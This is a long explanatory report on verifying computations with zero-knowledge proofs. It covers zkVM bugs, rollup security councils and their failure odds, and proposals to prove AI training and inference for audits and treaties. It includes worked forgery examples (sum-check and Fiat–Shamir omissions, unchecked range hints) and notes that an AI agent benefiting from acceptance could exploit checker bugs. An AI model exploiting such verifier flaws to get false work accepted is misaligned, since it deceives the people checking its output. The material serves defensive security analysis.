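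The checker itself can have bugs. In an online discussion among Lean's users, Böving (2026) explained an exploit in which a malformed object made comparisons in the kernel's natural-number code return "true" when they shouldn't. Böving had hoped to prevent this kind of exploit in comparator by restricting the input format. The risk is small when a developer writes a proof in good faith, but greater when the proof comes from a contestant or an AI agent that gains from getting it accepted.

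### Keeping a proof attached to the code

zkVMs can have several releases a year, and some verification projects cover versions that are now deprecated. OpenVM 2.0, for example, introduced a new proof system with a different lookup argument. zkSecurity's audit notes that almost all of the proof-system code was new. Any theorem that assumes the records cancel now depends on that new argument.

Gunton recommends recording the exact versions of the code and specification, and repeating the extraction and proofs whenever the relevant code changes. The original SP1 project didn't record which version of SP1 its constraints came from. Nethermind's tool for Pico adds the code version and a timestamp to its output. AI makes it easier to repair proofs after an update, but people must still review any change to the specification.

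In July 2026, Kolozyan and colleagues reported that no zkVM had been verified end to end. In August, OpenVM extended its proofs to two hash circuits, but not to the lookup argument, proof system or verifier. The Ethereum Foundation's Verified zkEVM project aims for bug-free zkVMs by 2027, according to zkSecurity. That will require a proof of each component and proofs that connect them.

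## Redundant provers, security councils and emergency powers (2022–2026)

Until those proofs exist, any rollup's verifier may contain bugs, so almost all rollups let a group of people overrule or replace it. The group usually acts through a multisig, a contract that carries out an instruction only when enough members, such as six out of eight, have signed it.

Someone must have the power to replace a rollup's verifier even after developers have written a fix for a bug, because changing a circuit usually changes its verification key. In May 2025, the developers of Plonky3 found errors in the library's FRI verifier. Scroll's prover depended on that library, so the Scroll Security Council had to approve a new verifier contract. The signers who hold this power are part of the trusted computing base. zkSecurity points out that an attacker who controls a rollup's multisig could install a verifier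 that accepts any proof and take everyone's money.

### Training wheels

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, called these overrides training wheels. His *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels* (2022) described three stages for removing them. At stage 0, a multisig can decide the results, even with no working proof system. At stage 1, a proof system decides, but six of eight council members can overrule it. At least three of the eight must come from outside the organisation that runs the rollup, so the other members cannot overrule the proof system alone. At stage 2, the council can step in only when the proof system has an undeniable bug, for example when it accepts proofs of two different results for the same transactions.

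L2BEAT, which monitors Ethereum's rollups, turned the proposal into a public rating in 2023. The main thresholds in late 2026, from L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* and a later amendment, are:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can overrule the proof system | 75% of a council of at least eight | A council, but only for bugs detected on the blockchain |
| Notice before other upgrades | 7 days | 30 days |
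| Shortest time to challenge a result, in rollups that rely on challenges | 5 days | 7 days |

In April 2026 the amendment, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update*, cut the Stage 1 challenge period from seven days to five. The new period allows one day for a challenger to outbid an attacker who pays to keep the challenge off the blockchain, and four days for network failures.

L2BEAT has also raised its standards, and even Stage 0 now requires a proper proof system. Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* reported in August 2025 that only 26 of 136 projects had kept their status under the new rules, and only eight had reached Stage 1. In February 2026, L2BEAT's *New Stage 1 requirements for L2 proving systems* added a requirement that outsiders be able to rebuild the verifier contract and its key from published source code. Such a check could have exposed the obsolete key in Aztec 2.0.

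The stages don't measure how likely a rollup is to have bugs. L2BEAT's explainer *The Stages Framework* (2025) warns that a team could easily deploy a very unsafe Stage 2 project. Stage 2 also makes urgent repairs harder. In the discussion of the 2022 proposal, someone asked what would happen if a serious bug needed fixing before the upgrade delay ended. The reply was, "Then we're screwed, and that is a risk that we have to take."

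### When a council makes a rollup safer

Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, worked out when each stage is safest. He assumed that each council member has an independent 10% chance of being "broken", meaning that they would sign a wrong result and fail to sign a right one. If p is the probability that the proof system fails, the rollup fails with probability:

- 0.27% at stage 0, where four of seven members decide
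- 3.81% · p + 0.0023% at stage 1, where six of eight can overrule the proof system
- p at stage 2

The first term for stage 1 covers a false proof that the council can't overturn because at least three members are broken. The second covers six or more broken members, who can force a false result by themselves. Some values show how the best choice changes:

| Proof system fails | Stage 0 fails | Stage 1 fails | Stage 2 fails |
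|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.040% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.0062% | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | 0.001% |

With these assumptions, stage 1 is safest when p is between about 1 in 41,000 and 7%. No zkVM developer could currently show that p is below 1 in 41,000, so under this model, keeping a council for a long time seems safer.

That conclusion depends heavily on the members being independent. Buterin acknowledges that they could collude, or all be coerced or hacked in the same way. If we add a 1% chance that the whole council is compromised at once, stage 1 fails at least 1% of the time however good the proof system is, and stage 2 becomes safer once p falls below about 1%.

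Signers sometimes fail together. In September 2026, about 4,000 BTC left Liquid, a Bitcoin-linked network that requires signatures from 11 of 15 keys to release its reserves. According to Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream’s Liquid Network*, exactly 11 keys signed the payout, although the tokens exchanged for the coins should never have existed. If each key had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of at least 11 failing together would be about 1 in 100 million. Protos couldn't establish the cause, but a company involved blamed a bug in Elements, the software Liquid runs on. A bug in shared software could make all the signers who rely on that software fail, however many there are.

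Buterin concludes that stage 0 is almost never justified, but that moving to stage 2 too quickly is also a mistake, especially if it takes effort away from improving the proof system. He wants sites like L2BEAT to show both a rollup's stage and how mature its proof system is.

### Requiring two kinds of proof

A rollup can also depend less on any one proof system by using several. In *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, Buterin recommended requiring two of three provers to agree: a zkEVM, a trusted execution environment (secure hardware that signs the result of a program it has run), and an optimistic prover, which accepts a claimed result unless someone challenges it in time and shows it is wrong.

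If the zkEVM and the hardware agree, the result is final immediately. If only one of them approves it, users wait seven days, and the result stands only if the optimistic process clearly supports it. A council may change the hardware's program at once but must wait 30 days to change the other two, so a dishonest council could take over only one of the three votes without warning.

Redundant provers help less when they share faults. Suppose that an attacker can exploit each of two provers with probability 5%. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.05 · 0.05 = 0.25%. If instead a fifth of each prover's failures come from code or a specification that both share, the shared faults break both provers with probability 1%. The remaining faults, at 4% for each prover, coincide with probability 0.16%, so the total is about 1.16%. Requiring a third prover with the same shared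 part to agree would lower this only to about 1.01%.

Requiring agreement also makes the rollup more likely to get stuck. If each prover has an independent 5% chance of failing to produce a proof, a rollup that needs two provers to agree gets stuck 9.75% of the time. A two-of-three system gets stuck only 0.73% of the time, but a forger can then choose which two provers to attack, so the chance of a successful forgery also rises to 0.73%.

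Independent failure is a poor assumption even for programs written separately. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. On a million test inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. zkVMs have shared code as well as specifications. SP1 and OpenVM both used Plonky3, and the bugs involving register x0 appeared in three separate codebases.

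Another of Buterin's reasons not to rely on two zkEVMs is that an attacker who finds a bug in one can keep it secret until they find a bug in the other. He would accept a second zkEVM in the optimistic role, because an attacker would then need the first to accept a false result and the second to be unable to prove the true one. He considers this much less likely than two soundness failures. The attack may still be realistic, since Arguzz found more completeness bugs than soundness bugs in zkVMs, and an attacker could submit a transaction designed to crash the second prover.

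Polygon's zkEVM rollup had a simpler safeguard that compared one proof system with itself. According to L2BEAT, the rollup would enter an "Emergency Mode" if someone submitted two valid proofs with different results for the same transactions. Such a contradiction proves there is a bug but doesn't show which result is false. The safeguard also helps only if someone submits the second proof before a thief takes the money. L2BEAT's *Governance Review 93* reports that Polygon was preparing to close the network.

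Under the Ethereum Foundation's July 2025 plan for the main chain, validators would also check several proofs, perhaps three, made by different zkVMs running different implementations of Ethereum's rules. The main chain has no security council, so if the same bug affected enough of those proofs, people would have to agree on a fork to undo the damage.

### Scroll with and without a council

In 2025, Scroll handed control of its contracts to a council of 12 independent members, nine of whom had to sign any change. The council soon had to deal with a bug in OpenVM, whose developers reported on 17 April that a range check in their circuit was too loose. The highest byte of the program counter had to fit in 6 bits, but the circuit allowed 8. The code skipped the first byte and then numbered the rest from zero, so the last byte never got the number that triggered the stricter check. Swapping two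 function calls corrected the numbering.

Five days later, a researcher reported a flaw in Scroll's bridge that could have let an attacker mint unlimited tokens. The developers paused the affected contract the same day. Council members checked the fix independently and signed the upgrade, which took effect on 25 April. Scroll acknowledged that there had been no time for a full external audit, so the council's review was one of the few outside checks. In February 2026, while the council was still in place, Scroll (2026) reported another emergency repair. Its proving program returned 1 on a pairing check for certain invalid curve points, while the ordinary Ethereum software returned 0.

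Two months later, Scroll's *Governance Update* (2026) proposed dissolving the council, arguing that it no longer did enough to justify its cost. The post didn't give the cost. Scroll described its infrastructure as mature and thoroughly audited, and promised to look for a new council structure suited to market conditions.

Delegates, who vote on behalf of token holders, asked why Scroll hadn't considered a cheaper council, who would sign for the replacement, and whether any signers would be independent. One asked why there was no binding vote, and another said the decision seemed to have been made already. According to L2BEAT's *Scroll*, the token holders' on-chain votes only gauge opinion, because they can't trigger changes to the contracts.

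On 1 June, a multisig of four team members, three of whom must sign, took over. Scroll dropped to Stage 0, and users lost any guaranteed time to leave before an upgrade. Scroll still needed urgent upgrades. Its *Announcement* of its move to OpenVM 1.6.0 that month lists fixes for four critical advisories. In November, the team multisig alone approved the emergency repair of the verifier contract.

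Buterin's assumption that each member has an independent 10% chance of being broken allows a rough comparison of the two groups. The chance that at least three of the four members are broken is 0.37%, compared with about one in six million for at least nine of the council's 12. The smaller group is also more likely to be unable to act (5.2% compared with 2.6%), because two broken members can block it, while blocking the council takes four. The actual difference may be greater, because four colleagues at one company are less independent than 12 outsiders.

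So the case for the team multisig rests on cost and speed. Coordinating nine outsiders during an attack can take too long. But Scroll's record doesn't show that the council was slow. The bridge repair took three days from report to upgrade, and the November repair took seven. The bugs were different, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

A rollup can let a small group stop withdrawals quickly while requiring a larger, more independent group to change the verifier. Buterin suggests letting any single council member delay withdrawals for a week or two. ZKsync's *Incident Report*, about a circuit bug in August 2025, says that three of the council's 12 members could have frozen the protocol, though they didn't need to. A small group could abuse a pause to trap users' money, so a rollup also needs a rule for who can end it. Before Scroll's council was dissolved, a minority of its members could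 end a pause.

### Arguments over emergency powers

Even a large, independent council may be unable to do what the rules expect of it. Starknet met one Stage 1 requirement by registering three of its 12 council members as a backup prover in case the main operator stopped working or censored users. In its *Stage 1 requirements update*, L2BEAT doubts that they could run the necessary equipment quickly enough. L2BEAT proposed that Stage 1 protections work even if the council never acts. A counter-proposal placed this requirement in Stage 2, on the grounds that Stage 1 is meant for systems that an honest council can rescue.

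Others object to councils having so much power. In April 2026, Arbitrum's council froze 30,766 ETH held by an attacker who had exploited KelpDAO, a separate project. A Stage 2 council would have had no authority to do this, because there was no contradiction in Arbitrum's proofs. U.Today's *Schwartz Compares Arbitrum's Emergency to Bitcoin's 2010 Bug* quotes a critic who called the council's power over the contracts "a coercion mechanism". David Schwartz, Ripple's former technology chief, replied that Bitcoin's users had also changed the rules and rolled back their blockchain in 2010, after a bug created 184 billion coins.

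Bitcoin's node operators each decided whether to install the new software, as Zcash's did in the Orchard emergency, whereas Arbitrum's council acted without asking node operators. But after Aztec Connect's developers gave up their powers, nobody could stop a thief.

Rollup users who disagree with a council's change can protect themselves by withdrawing before it takes effect, if the project gives them an exit window. IPTF, an Ethereum documentation site, cites a 2025 study of 129 projects in which 86% allowed immediate upgrades without one.

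## Proposals to prove AI training and inference (2023–2026)

Unlike rollup users, who can at least see when a council replaces the verifier, an AI company's customers can't see when it replaces the model, because the company runs the model on its own machines and sends them only the answers. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that a company could quietly serve a smaller model than the one it advertises, or skip part of a customer's data when fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular task).

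Researchers have proposed proofs that would expose such substitutions while keeping the weights secret. A proof could support any of these claims:

- An output came from a committed model (a proof of inference).
- A committed model came from committed data by a stated procedure (a proof of training).
- A committed model earned a stated score on a test, such as a safety evaluation.

A test score is useful to customers only if the proofs attached to the answers they receive use the same commitment as the test. Otherwise the company could test one model and serve another. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, describe how commitments could link proofs from the raw data to the deployed model. They knew of no working system that covered the whole chain.

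### Proving one answer

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers, called activations, by a matrix of weights and usually applies a non-linear function to the results. The company first publishes a commitment to all the weights, and every later proof has to use weights that match it. Otherwise, the company could run any model.

Proof systems need integers, so the software multiplies each weight and activation by a power of two and rounds the result. At a scale of 16, for example, 0.3125 becomes 5 and 0.625 becomes 10. Their product, 50, has a scale of 16 · 16, so the circuit divides by 16 to return to the original scale. Since 50 = 3 · 16 + 2, it keeps the quotient, 3, which represents 0.1875. The prover supplies the quotient and remainder as hints. If no range check keeps the remainder below 16, the prover can supply a quotient of 0 and a remainder of 50, which sets the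 activation to zero.

Matrix products make up most of the work. Each entry is a sum of products, such as 2 · 4 + 3 · 5 = 23 for the activations 2 and 3 and the weights 4 and 5. Many systems check these sums with the sum-check protocol. Modulo 97, it works as follows:

1. The activations define the line A(t) = 2 + t, which equals 2 at t = 0 and 3 at t = 1. The weights define W(t) = 4 + t in the same way.
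2. The prover sends g(t) = A(t) · W(t) = 8 + 6t + t². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 15 = 23.
3. The verifier picks a random t, say 10, and computes g(10) = 168 ≡ 71.
4. The prover shows from the weight commitment that W(10) = 14. The verifier checks that A(10) · W(10) = 12 · 14 ≡ 71.

A dishonest prover claiming 50 instead of 23 could send 70 + 6t + t², which passes step 2 because 70 + 77 = 147 ≡ 50. At t = 10 this polynomial equals 36, so step 4 fails. But if the software didn't check W(10) against the commitment, the prover could pass step 4 by claiming that W(10) = 3, because 12 · 3 = 36. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds.

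A proof must similarly link the activations from one layer to the next. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) adapts the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 for proofs. Its system uses a different random check for matrix products, but it also requires each layer's input to match the previous layer's output. Without this constraint, a prover could start any layer from invented activations and still pass the other checks by doing the remaining arithmetic correctly.

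Non-linear functions are awkward to write as equations, so circuits usually look them up in a table of allowed input–output pairs. For ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the table contains (−5, 0) and (5, 5). The circuit must check that the input and output appear in the same row. If it checked the two columns separately, a prover could claim that ReLU maps −5 to 5, since −5 is an allowed input and 5 is an allowed output.

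Finally, the published answer must equal the last layer's result. If the circuit lacks this constraint, the prover can compute one score honestly and publish another. For a language model, the circuit must also cover the rule that turns the final scores into words.

### Saving time by removing checks

*Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies circuits from ezkl and zkml, two programs that convert trained models into constraints. Both build each operation from a template that contains every check it might need, so many checks repeat what other constraints already guarantee. The paper's tool removed 25.5% of the constraints on average and cut proving time by about a third.

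Removing checks that each look redundant can make a circuit unsound. Suppose a circuit that works modulo 97 requires x + y = 10 and limits both x and y to between 0 and 10. Either limit can be removed safely if the other remains, but removing both would let a prover use x = 50 and y = 57, which add up to 10 modulo 97. The tool avoids this by recording which constraints each conclusion depends on and rejecting circular arguments. Developers who leave out checks by hand, as circom-pairing's did, don't have this protection.

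### Chaining the steps of training

In each training step, the software runs the model on a batch of examples, works backwards to find how each weight affected the error, and adjusts the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, an early system for proving that these steps were done correctly. Kaizen extends the proof after each step, so the developer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance.

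A proof of training must show that each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. For example, a model with one weight, w, predicts w · x for an input x, and if the right answer is y, training subtracts x · (w · x − y)/4 from w. Starting from w = 3, the example x = 2, y = 10 moves the weight to 5, and then x = 1, y = 9 moves it to 6. If no constraint linked the steps, a dishonest developer could start the second step from 13, a weight obtained by undeclared training, and finish at 12, and both updates would still be correct. The proof must also show that each example belongs to the committed dataset, or the developer could train on data it never declared.

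Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image classifier, according to *zkLLMPoT* (2026). More recent systems can handle language models, but mainly for a form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. One such system is VeriLoRA, and its developers reported that proving a step took about 1,000 times as long as running it. Xia and colleagues measured a larger gap for a 7-billion-parameter model, with proving taking 5,000 times as long as running for short inputs and 11,100 times as long for inputs of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words).

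Other proposals avoid proving every training step. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases the proof on how close the finished model is to the optimum for its training data. With *zkLLMPoT*, the developer commits to a saved copy of the model, the auditor chooses test inputs, and the developer proves that the model reaches the claimed result on them. The computation needed doesn't depend on the length of the training run. But this proof provides much less evidence about the training itself, because a model also trained on forbidden data could achieve the same result.

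### Proving times and frontier scale

Xia and colleagues collected these figures from the systems' developers. The systems use different hardware and security levels, so the times aren't directly comparable:

| System | Parameters | What it proves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 s |
| DeepProve (2026) | 270 million | Generated text | 0.7–0.9 s per token |
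| Attestable (2026) | 31 billion | Generated text | 0.019 s per token |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | 13 billion | One LoRA step | about 250 s |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | Main operations of one 512-token audit | 131 s |

The Attestable figure comes from a company's blog post and has not been peer reviewed. If it is accurate, proving is now about 20 times faster per token than with zkLLM, on a model more than twice as large. Independent tests, however, found slower proving and outright failures. Xia and colleagues ran a modified version of zkLLM's public code on a 7-billion-parameter model. One layer took 47.8 seconds, or about 25 minutes for all 32 layers. That is nearly twice the reported time for the 13-billion-parameter model, although they used different hardware. DeepProve failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration they tried.

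The largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, 31 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter models in the table. A frontier training run can take millions of steps. At VeriLoRA's speed, a single GPU would take about eight years to prove one million LoRA steps on a 13-billion-parameter model. A developer who had saved the weights between steps could prove many steps in parallel, so the total computation matters more than the waiting time.

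*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that proving a training run takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. If cost scales with computation, proving a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion. Full proofs of frontier training are therefore far too expensive with the methods behind that estimate, but proofs of single answers from mid-sized models are already possible.

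### Opening random parts of the computation

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) proposes checking only a small part of each computation. The provider uses a Merkle tree to commit to every activation. The verifier then picks one number in the output at random and asks for all the activations that fed into it. The verifier recomputes the number from those activations and the committed weights, then picks one of the activations at random and repeats the check one layer further back, until it reaches the input.

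Checking isolated activations would work badly because, in the researchers' experiments, differences between models typically appeared only in late layers. A random check in an early layer would probably pass even if the answer was false. A path from output to input always includes the late layers and ends at data the verifier already knows.

This takes the provider milliseconds instead of minutes, but gives a weaker guarantee, which the researchers call other-model soundness. The client can detect a provider that used a model that behaves substantially differently from the promised one. The method doesn't guarantee that every step was correct, and checking a random path may miss a provider that changes only a few activations. In tests on an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, several natural ways of faking the activations failed, but the claim that no better way of faking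 them exists is a conjecture.

If one check has a 1% chance of detecting cheating, 500 independent checks have a 99.3% chance of detecting it at least once. That may be enough to deter a provider that answers millions of questions and would be penalized if caught. Repeated checks are less useful when a single false answer is enough to cause the harm. The method also isn't zero-knowledge, because the provider reveals the sampled values.

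### Sampling a frontier training run

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose combining sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. Before training, the developer commits to the model's design, dataset and starting weights. During training, the developer's processors hash some of the intermediate values in every layer at every step, while a device on the network independently records the traffic between machines. An auditor can then challenge a particular step. The developer reruns that step and gives the intermediate values to a zkVM as private hints. The zkVM checks them against the earlier commitments and verifies a random sample of the arithmetic.

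Most earlier systems prove a version of the model converted to fixed-point integers, which differs slightly from the floating-point calculation the hardware performed. The proposed zkVM would check the floating-point calculation itself, using new precompiles. This works only if rerunning a step gives exactly the same bits, which ordinary training software doesn't guarantee. Enforcing this reproducibility accounts for most of the estimated overhead of 2% to 10% on a $100 million run.

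That range isn't comparable to Baker and colleagues' estimate, which is at least five million times higher. The range covers the extra work during training but not the work of generating the proofs, and the auditor would check only a sample. If a developer falsified one step in every thousand, an auditor who challenged 1,000 random steps would miss all the false ones 37% of the time, even if challenging a false step always exposed it.

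Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover training across several data centres, reinforcement learning after initial training, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They acknowledge that the last two are increasingly important to frontier AI.

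The trusted computing base would include the zkVM and its new precompiles, which could have the same kinds of missing constraints and poorly checked hints as existing zkVMs and their libraries. Formally verifying the precompiles would be worthwhile before anyone relied on them.

### What audits and treaties ask for

A United Nations brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), calls for parties to be able to attest to many kinds of claim, including properties of a training run. Baker and colleagues give the example of states checking that other states evaluate the risks of powerful models before deploying them widely. Balan and colleagues suggest that regulators enforcing the EU's AI Act could audit developers by checking proofs from each stage of development. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but regulators still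 rely on developers to report how many operations they used. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see checking the count as the most immediate use for their design.

Judgements about whether proofs could do these jobs have mostly concerned how much computation they require. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote Shavit's claim, in a 2023 paper, that such techniques "cannot efficiently execute computationally intensive programs", such as long training runs on billion-parameter models. Baker and colleagues also objected that proofs would reveal the model's architecture. Faster proofs that hide the architecture would answer both objections, but would not make the software sound.

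*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* comes closer to dealing with faulty software. It separates the machines that rerun computations from a few minimal components that hash data, compare results and control what information gets out. Only those components are security-critical, so reviewers would have less code to examine. The design's tentative first choice is to rerun random samples in an isolated facility, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature. Rerunning samples avoids the risk of missing constraints, but both sides have to trust the facility.

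*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking that a data centre is not training a frontier model. A verifier would check for a property that ordinary inference workloads have and frontier training can't have, without seeing confidential details of the work.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but the paper rates none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. It rates a technology's availability separately from its resistance to attack, and a working zero-knowledge prover shows only that the technology is available.

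### Known flaws in AI proving software

Few flaws in this software have been publicly reported. That is only weak evidence that the software is sound, because much of it is new research code that has protected little of value, which gives attackers little reason to study it.

One published flaw is in the refactored public version of zkLLM. Before timing the software, Xia and colleagues checked that it rejected bad inputs. It rejected shortened inputs, corrupted activations and incomplete weight files, but it accepted a proof after they changed the values of the weights. The code didn't tie those values to the claim it was proving, so a proof could pass for a model other than the advertised one. The code also runs interactively. Producing proofs that many auditors or treaty members could check later would require adding the Fiat–Shamir transform, which developers have often implemented incorrectly.

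A provider can also mislead customers with correct software. Xia and colleagues describe an attack by Gong, Liu and Li in which the provider keeps a large model's architecture and parameter count but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. For example, a layer that adds its result to its input does nothing if its weights make that result zero. The proof correctly shows that the answer came from the committed weights, but those weights don't form a useful large model. To rule this out, an auditor has to test the model behind the commitment, and customers have to check that their proofs use the same commitment.

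## A prover with a motive to cheat: audits and treaties

On a blockchain, the people who would gain from a forged proof are mostly outsiders who have to find a flaw before someone fixes it. In an AI audit, the party with a reason to cheat makes every proof and owns the model, the computers, and the records that could expose a false claim. No regulator or treaty relies on such proofs yet, so the claims below about how they would fail are inferred from past failures on blockchains, unless attributed to a named author.

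### Three settings compared

| | Blockchain | Audit of an AI company | Treaty between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the proofs | Users or an operator | The company under audit | A state, or companies it controls |
| What a cheat can spend | Usually one person's time | A company's staff and computers | An intelligence agency's budget |
| Reward for reporting a flaw | Bounties of up to hundreds of thousands of dollars | Perhaps a bounty, but an insider risks their job | A state may gain more from secrecy |
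| Trace of a forgery | Sometimes missing money | Probably none | Probably none |
| Undoing an acceptance | Rarely possible once money has moved | A regulator can withdraw approval but can't recall published weights | Nobody can undo what a rival has built |
| Who repairs the verifier | Developers, a multisig or a council | The regulator and its suppliers | All parties, by agreement |

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verifying AI agreements between rival states, assumes that the inspected state has the world's most advanced hacking capabilities and can secretly rehearse attacks on a copy of the equipment. Unlike a copied sensor, which may differ slightly from the original, a copied proof verifier is the same program, so a forgery that passes in private will also pass in the audit. Hornby tested his Orchard exploit on a private network for the same reason.

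This weakens the usual argument for random checks. The draft borrows from cryptography the principle that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If the penalty is ten times the gain, any chance of detection above 10% is enough. Repeated checks raise that chance, but only if a false claim can fail them. A prover with a reusable forgery passes every check, so a larger penalty makes no difference unless something other than the proof can expose the forgery.

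People noticed the Aztec thefts because money disappeared, but a false claim about training data takes no money from anyone's account. An employee could still report the false claim. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes as a separate layer of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but they say it is unclear how effective these programmes are, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

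### A race to find the same flaw

As an illustration, suppose a verifier has one undiscovered flaw. The cheat finds it at a constant rate of a per year, and the defender at a rate of d. In any short period, their chances of finding it are in the ratio a to d, so the cheat is first with probability

a/(a + d)

This is one half at equal rates and 80% if the cheat searches four times as fast.

However, the cheat needs only one flaw. If there are five independent flaws and both sides search equally fast, the defender finds all five first only one time in 32. Even if the defender searches four times as fast, the cheat finds at least one flaw first 67% of the time.

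If the cheat wins, the defender needs another 1/d years on average to find the flaw. At d = 0.25, the cheat can use it for an average of four years. If AI auditors make both sides ten times as fast, the odds of winning stay the same, but the average period of secret use falls to about five months. That would help a lot, but five months is still long enough for a large training run.

AI auditors may not help both sides equally. Audits with older models missed the Orchard flaw, and Hornby found it with a model released the day before. A frontier developer can use its newest model before anyone outside has it, so the company under audit might have better tools than its auditor. The auditor could demand access to the same model and run it on the verifier before the audit begins. If the defender finds a given flaw at a rate of 2.5 a year, a one-year head start leaves an 8% chance of missing it.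 But the head start requires hiding the code from the prover for that year, which also hides it from independent reviewers.

The observed lifetimes of bugs fit this model only loosely. The Orchard flaw lasted four years and the error in the Bulletproofs paper lasted longer, which would suggest that honest finders discover a given flaw at a rate of about 0.25 a year. But these are conspicuous cases, and the estimate necessarily omits flaws that remain undiscovered. A recorded lifetime also ends when someone reports the flaw, so it doesn't show whether anybody found it earlier and kept quiet. The rate also isn't constant, since it can jump when a new AI model comes out. The formula is useful for comparing policies but can't give the odds for a particular verifier.

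### Which failures carry over

Missing-constraint failures apply directly to AI verification. Xue and colleagues note that if a machine-learning circuit leaves any operation unconstrained, a malicious prover can assign its witness arbitrarily. The public zkLLM code that accepted altered weights is an example from AI software.

Hashing errors carry over too. *Unfaithful claims*, by Sheoran and Wik, describes the same Fiat–Shamir mistake in six systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Each omitted from the hash a value that the verifier later used. Developers fixed the six systems between October 2025 and March 2026, more than three years after the Frozen Heart disclosures.

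Several of these systems use sum-check, as many AI provers do. In a simple round, the prover claims that a line's values at 0 and 1 add up to H. To save space, the prover sends only the value at 0, and the verifier works out the slope from H. For example, the line 20 + 5X has the true sum 20 + 25 = 45. Suppose the hash omits H, and arithmetic is modulo 97. A forger sends 10 instead of 20, and the hash returns the challenge 6, where the true line has the value 50. The forger can then choose H so that the false line passes through the same point. H = 59 works because the slope becomes 59 − 2 · 10 = 39 and 10 + 39 · 6 = 244 ≡ 50, so the verifier accepts 59 as the sum.

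The attack on GKR-based proofs is a bigger problem in AI than in payments, because the prover may choose the program. The same is true of the bug that lets SP1, Pico and Ziren accept a malformed program that never halted. Leaving this bug unfixed is reasonable if the program's author is honest, but not if the company under audit writes the program.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid much of this danger by using one public program to check every training run. But that program reads a description of the model, and the developer keeps this description private. The auditor sees only a hash of it, so the program itself has to reject every malformed description.

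Misconfigured keys would matter for any system that needs a new trusted setup for each circuit, as Groth16 does. A company that often changed its model's architecture might need many setups, and the auditor would have to contribute to each one to keep the company from learning the setup's secret. In any system, the auditor would also have to rebuild the verification key from the source code to rule out an obsolete circuit like the one in Aztec 2.0.

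If every party to a treaty used the same zkVM, one flaw would let any of them cheat, and a state that found it would have a reason to keep it secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use RISC Zero as their reference zkVM. It once accepted a proof that 7 % 5 = 0, though their design would also work with other zkVMs.

### What a sound proof leaves open

Even flawless proofs would cover only the work that someone declares. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing are what their owners claim and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A state could prove every run in its registered data centres and still train a forbidden model in a hidden one. When a reader raised this objection to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the author agreed but left the problem out of scope, calling the solutions more political than technical.

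A developer might also be able to present a clean training record for a model that it trained in another way. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it may be impossible to know that a given record is the only feasible one that leads to the final weights.

Other claims depend on evidence from outside the computer, such as an expert's judgement that a model's answers are dangerous. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies computations that consult a source of such evidence. It models the source as a random function and proves that no method can verify all such computations while keeping the private data hidden, even if the verifier is allowed to run for longer than the computation itself.

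Their example is a company that claims to have a secret molecule that passes every test. The test results form a table with a row for each possible molecule and a column for each test. If the verifier never checks the secret molecule's row, the company can invent the results in it. But to ask the laboratory about that row, the verifier has to know which molecule it is for.

Chiesa and colleagues propose that the laboratory sign every result. The company can then prove that it holds valid signatures without revealing the molecule. The verifier has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to protect its signing key. An AI safety evaluation based on human judgement would need similar trust in the evaluators.

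### Remedies and their prices

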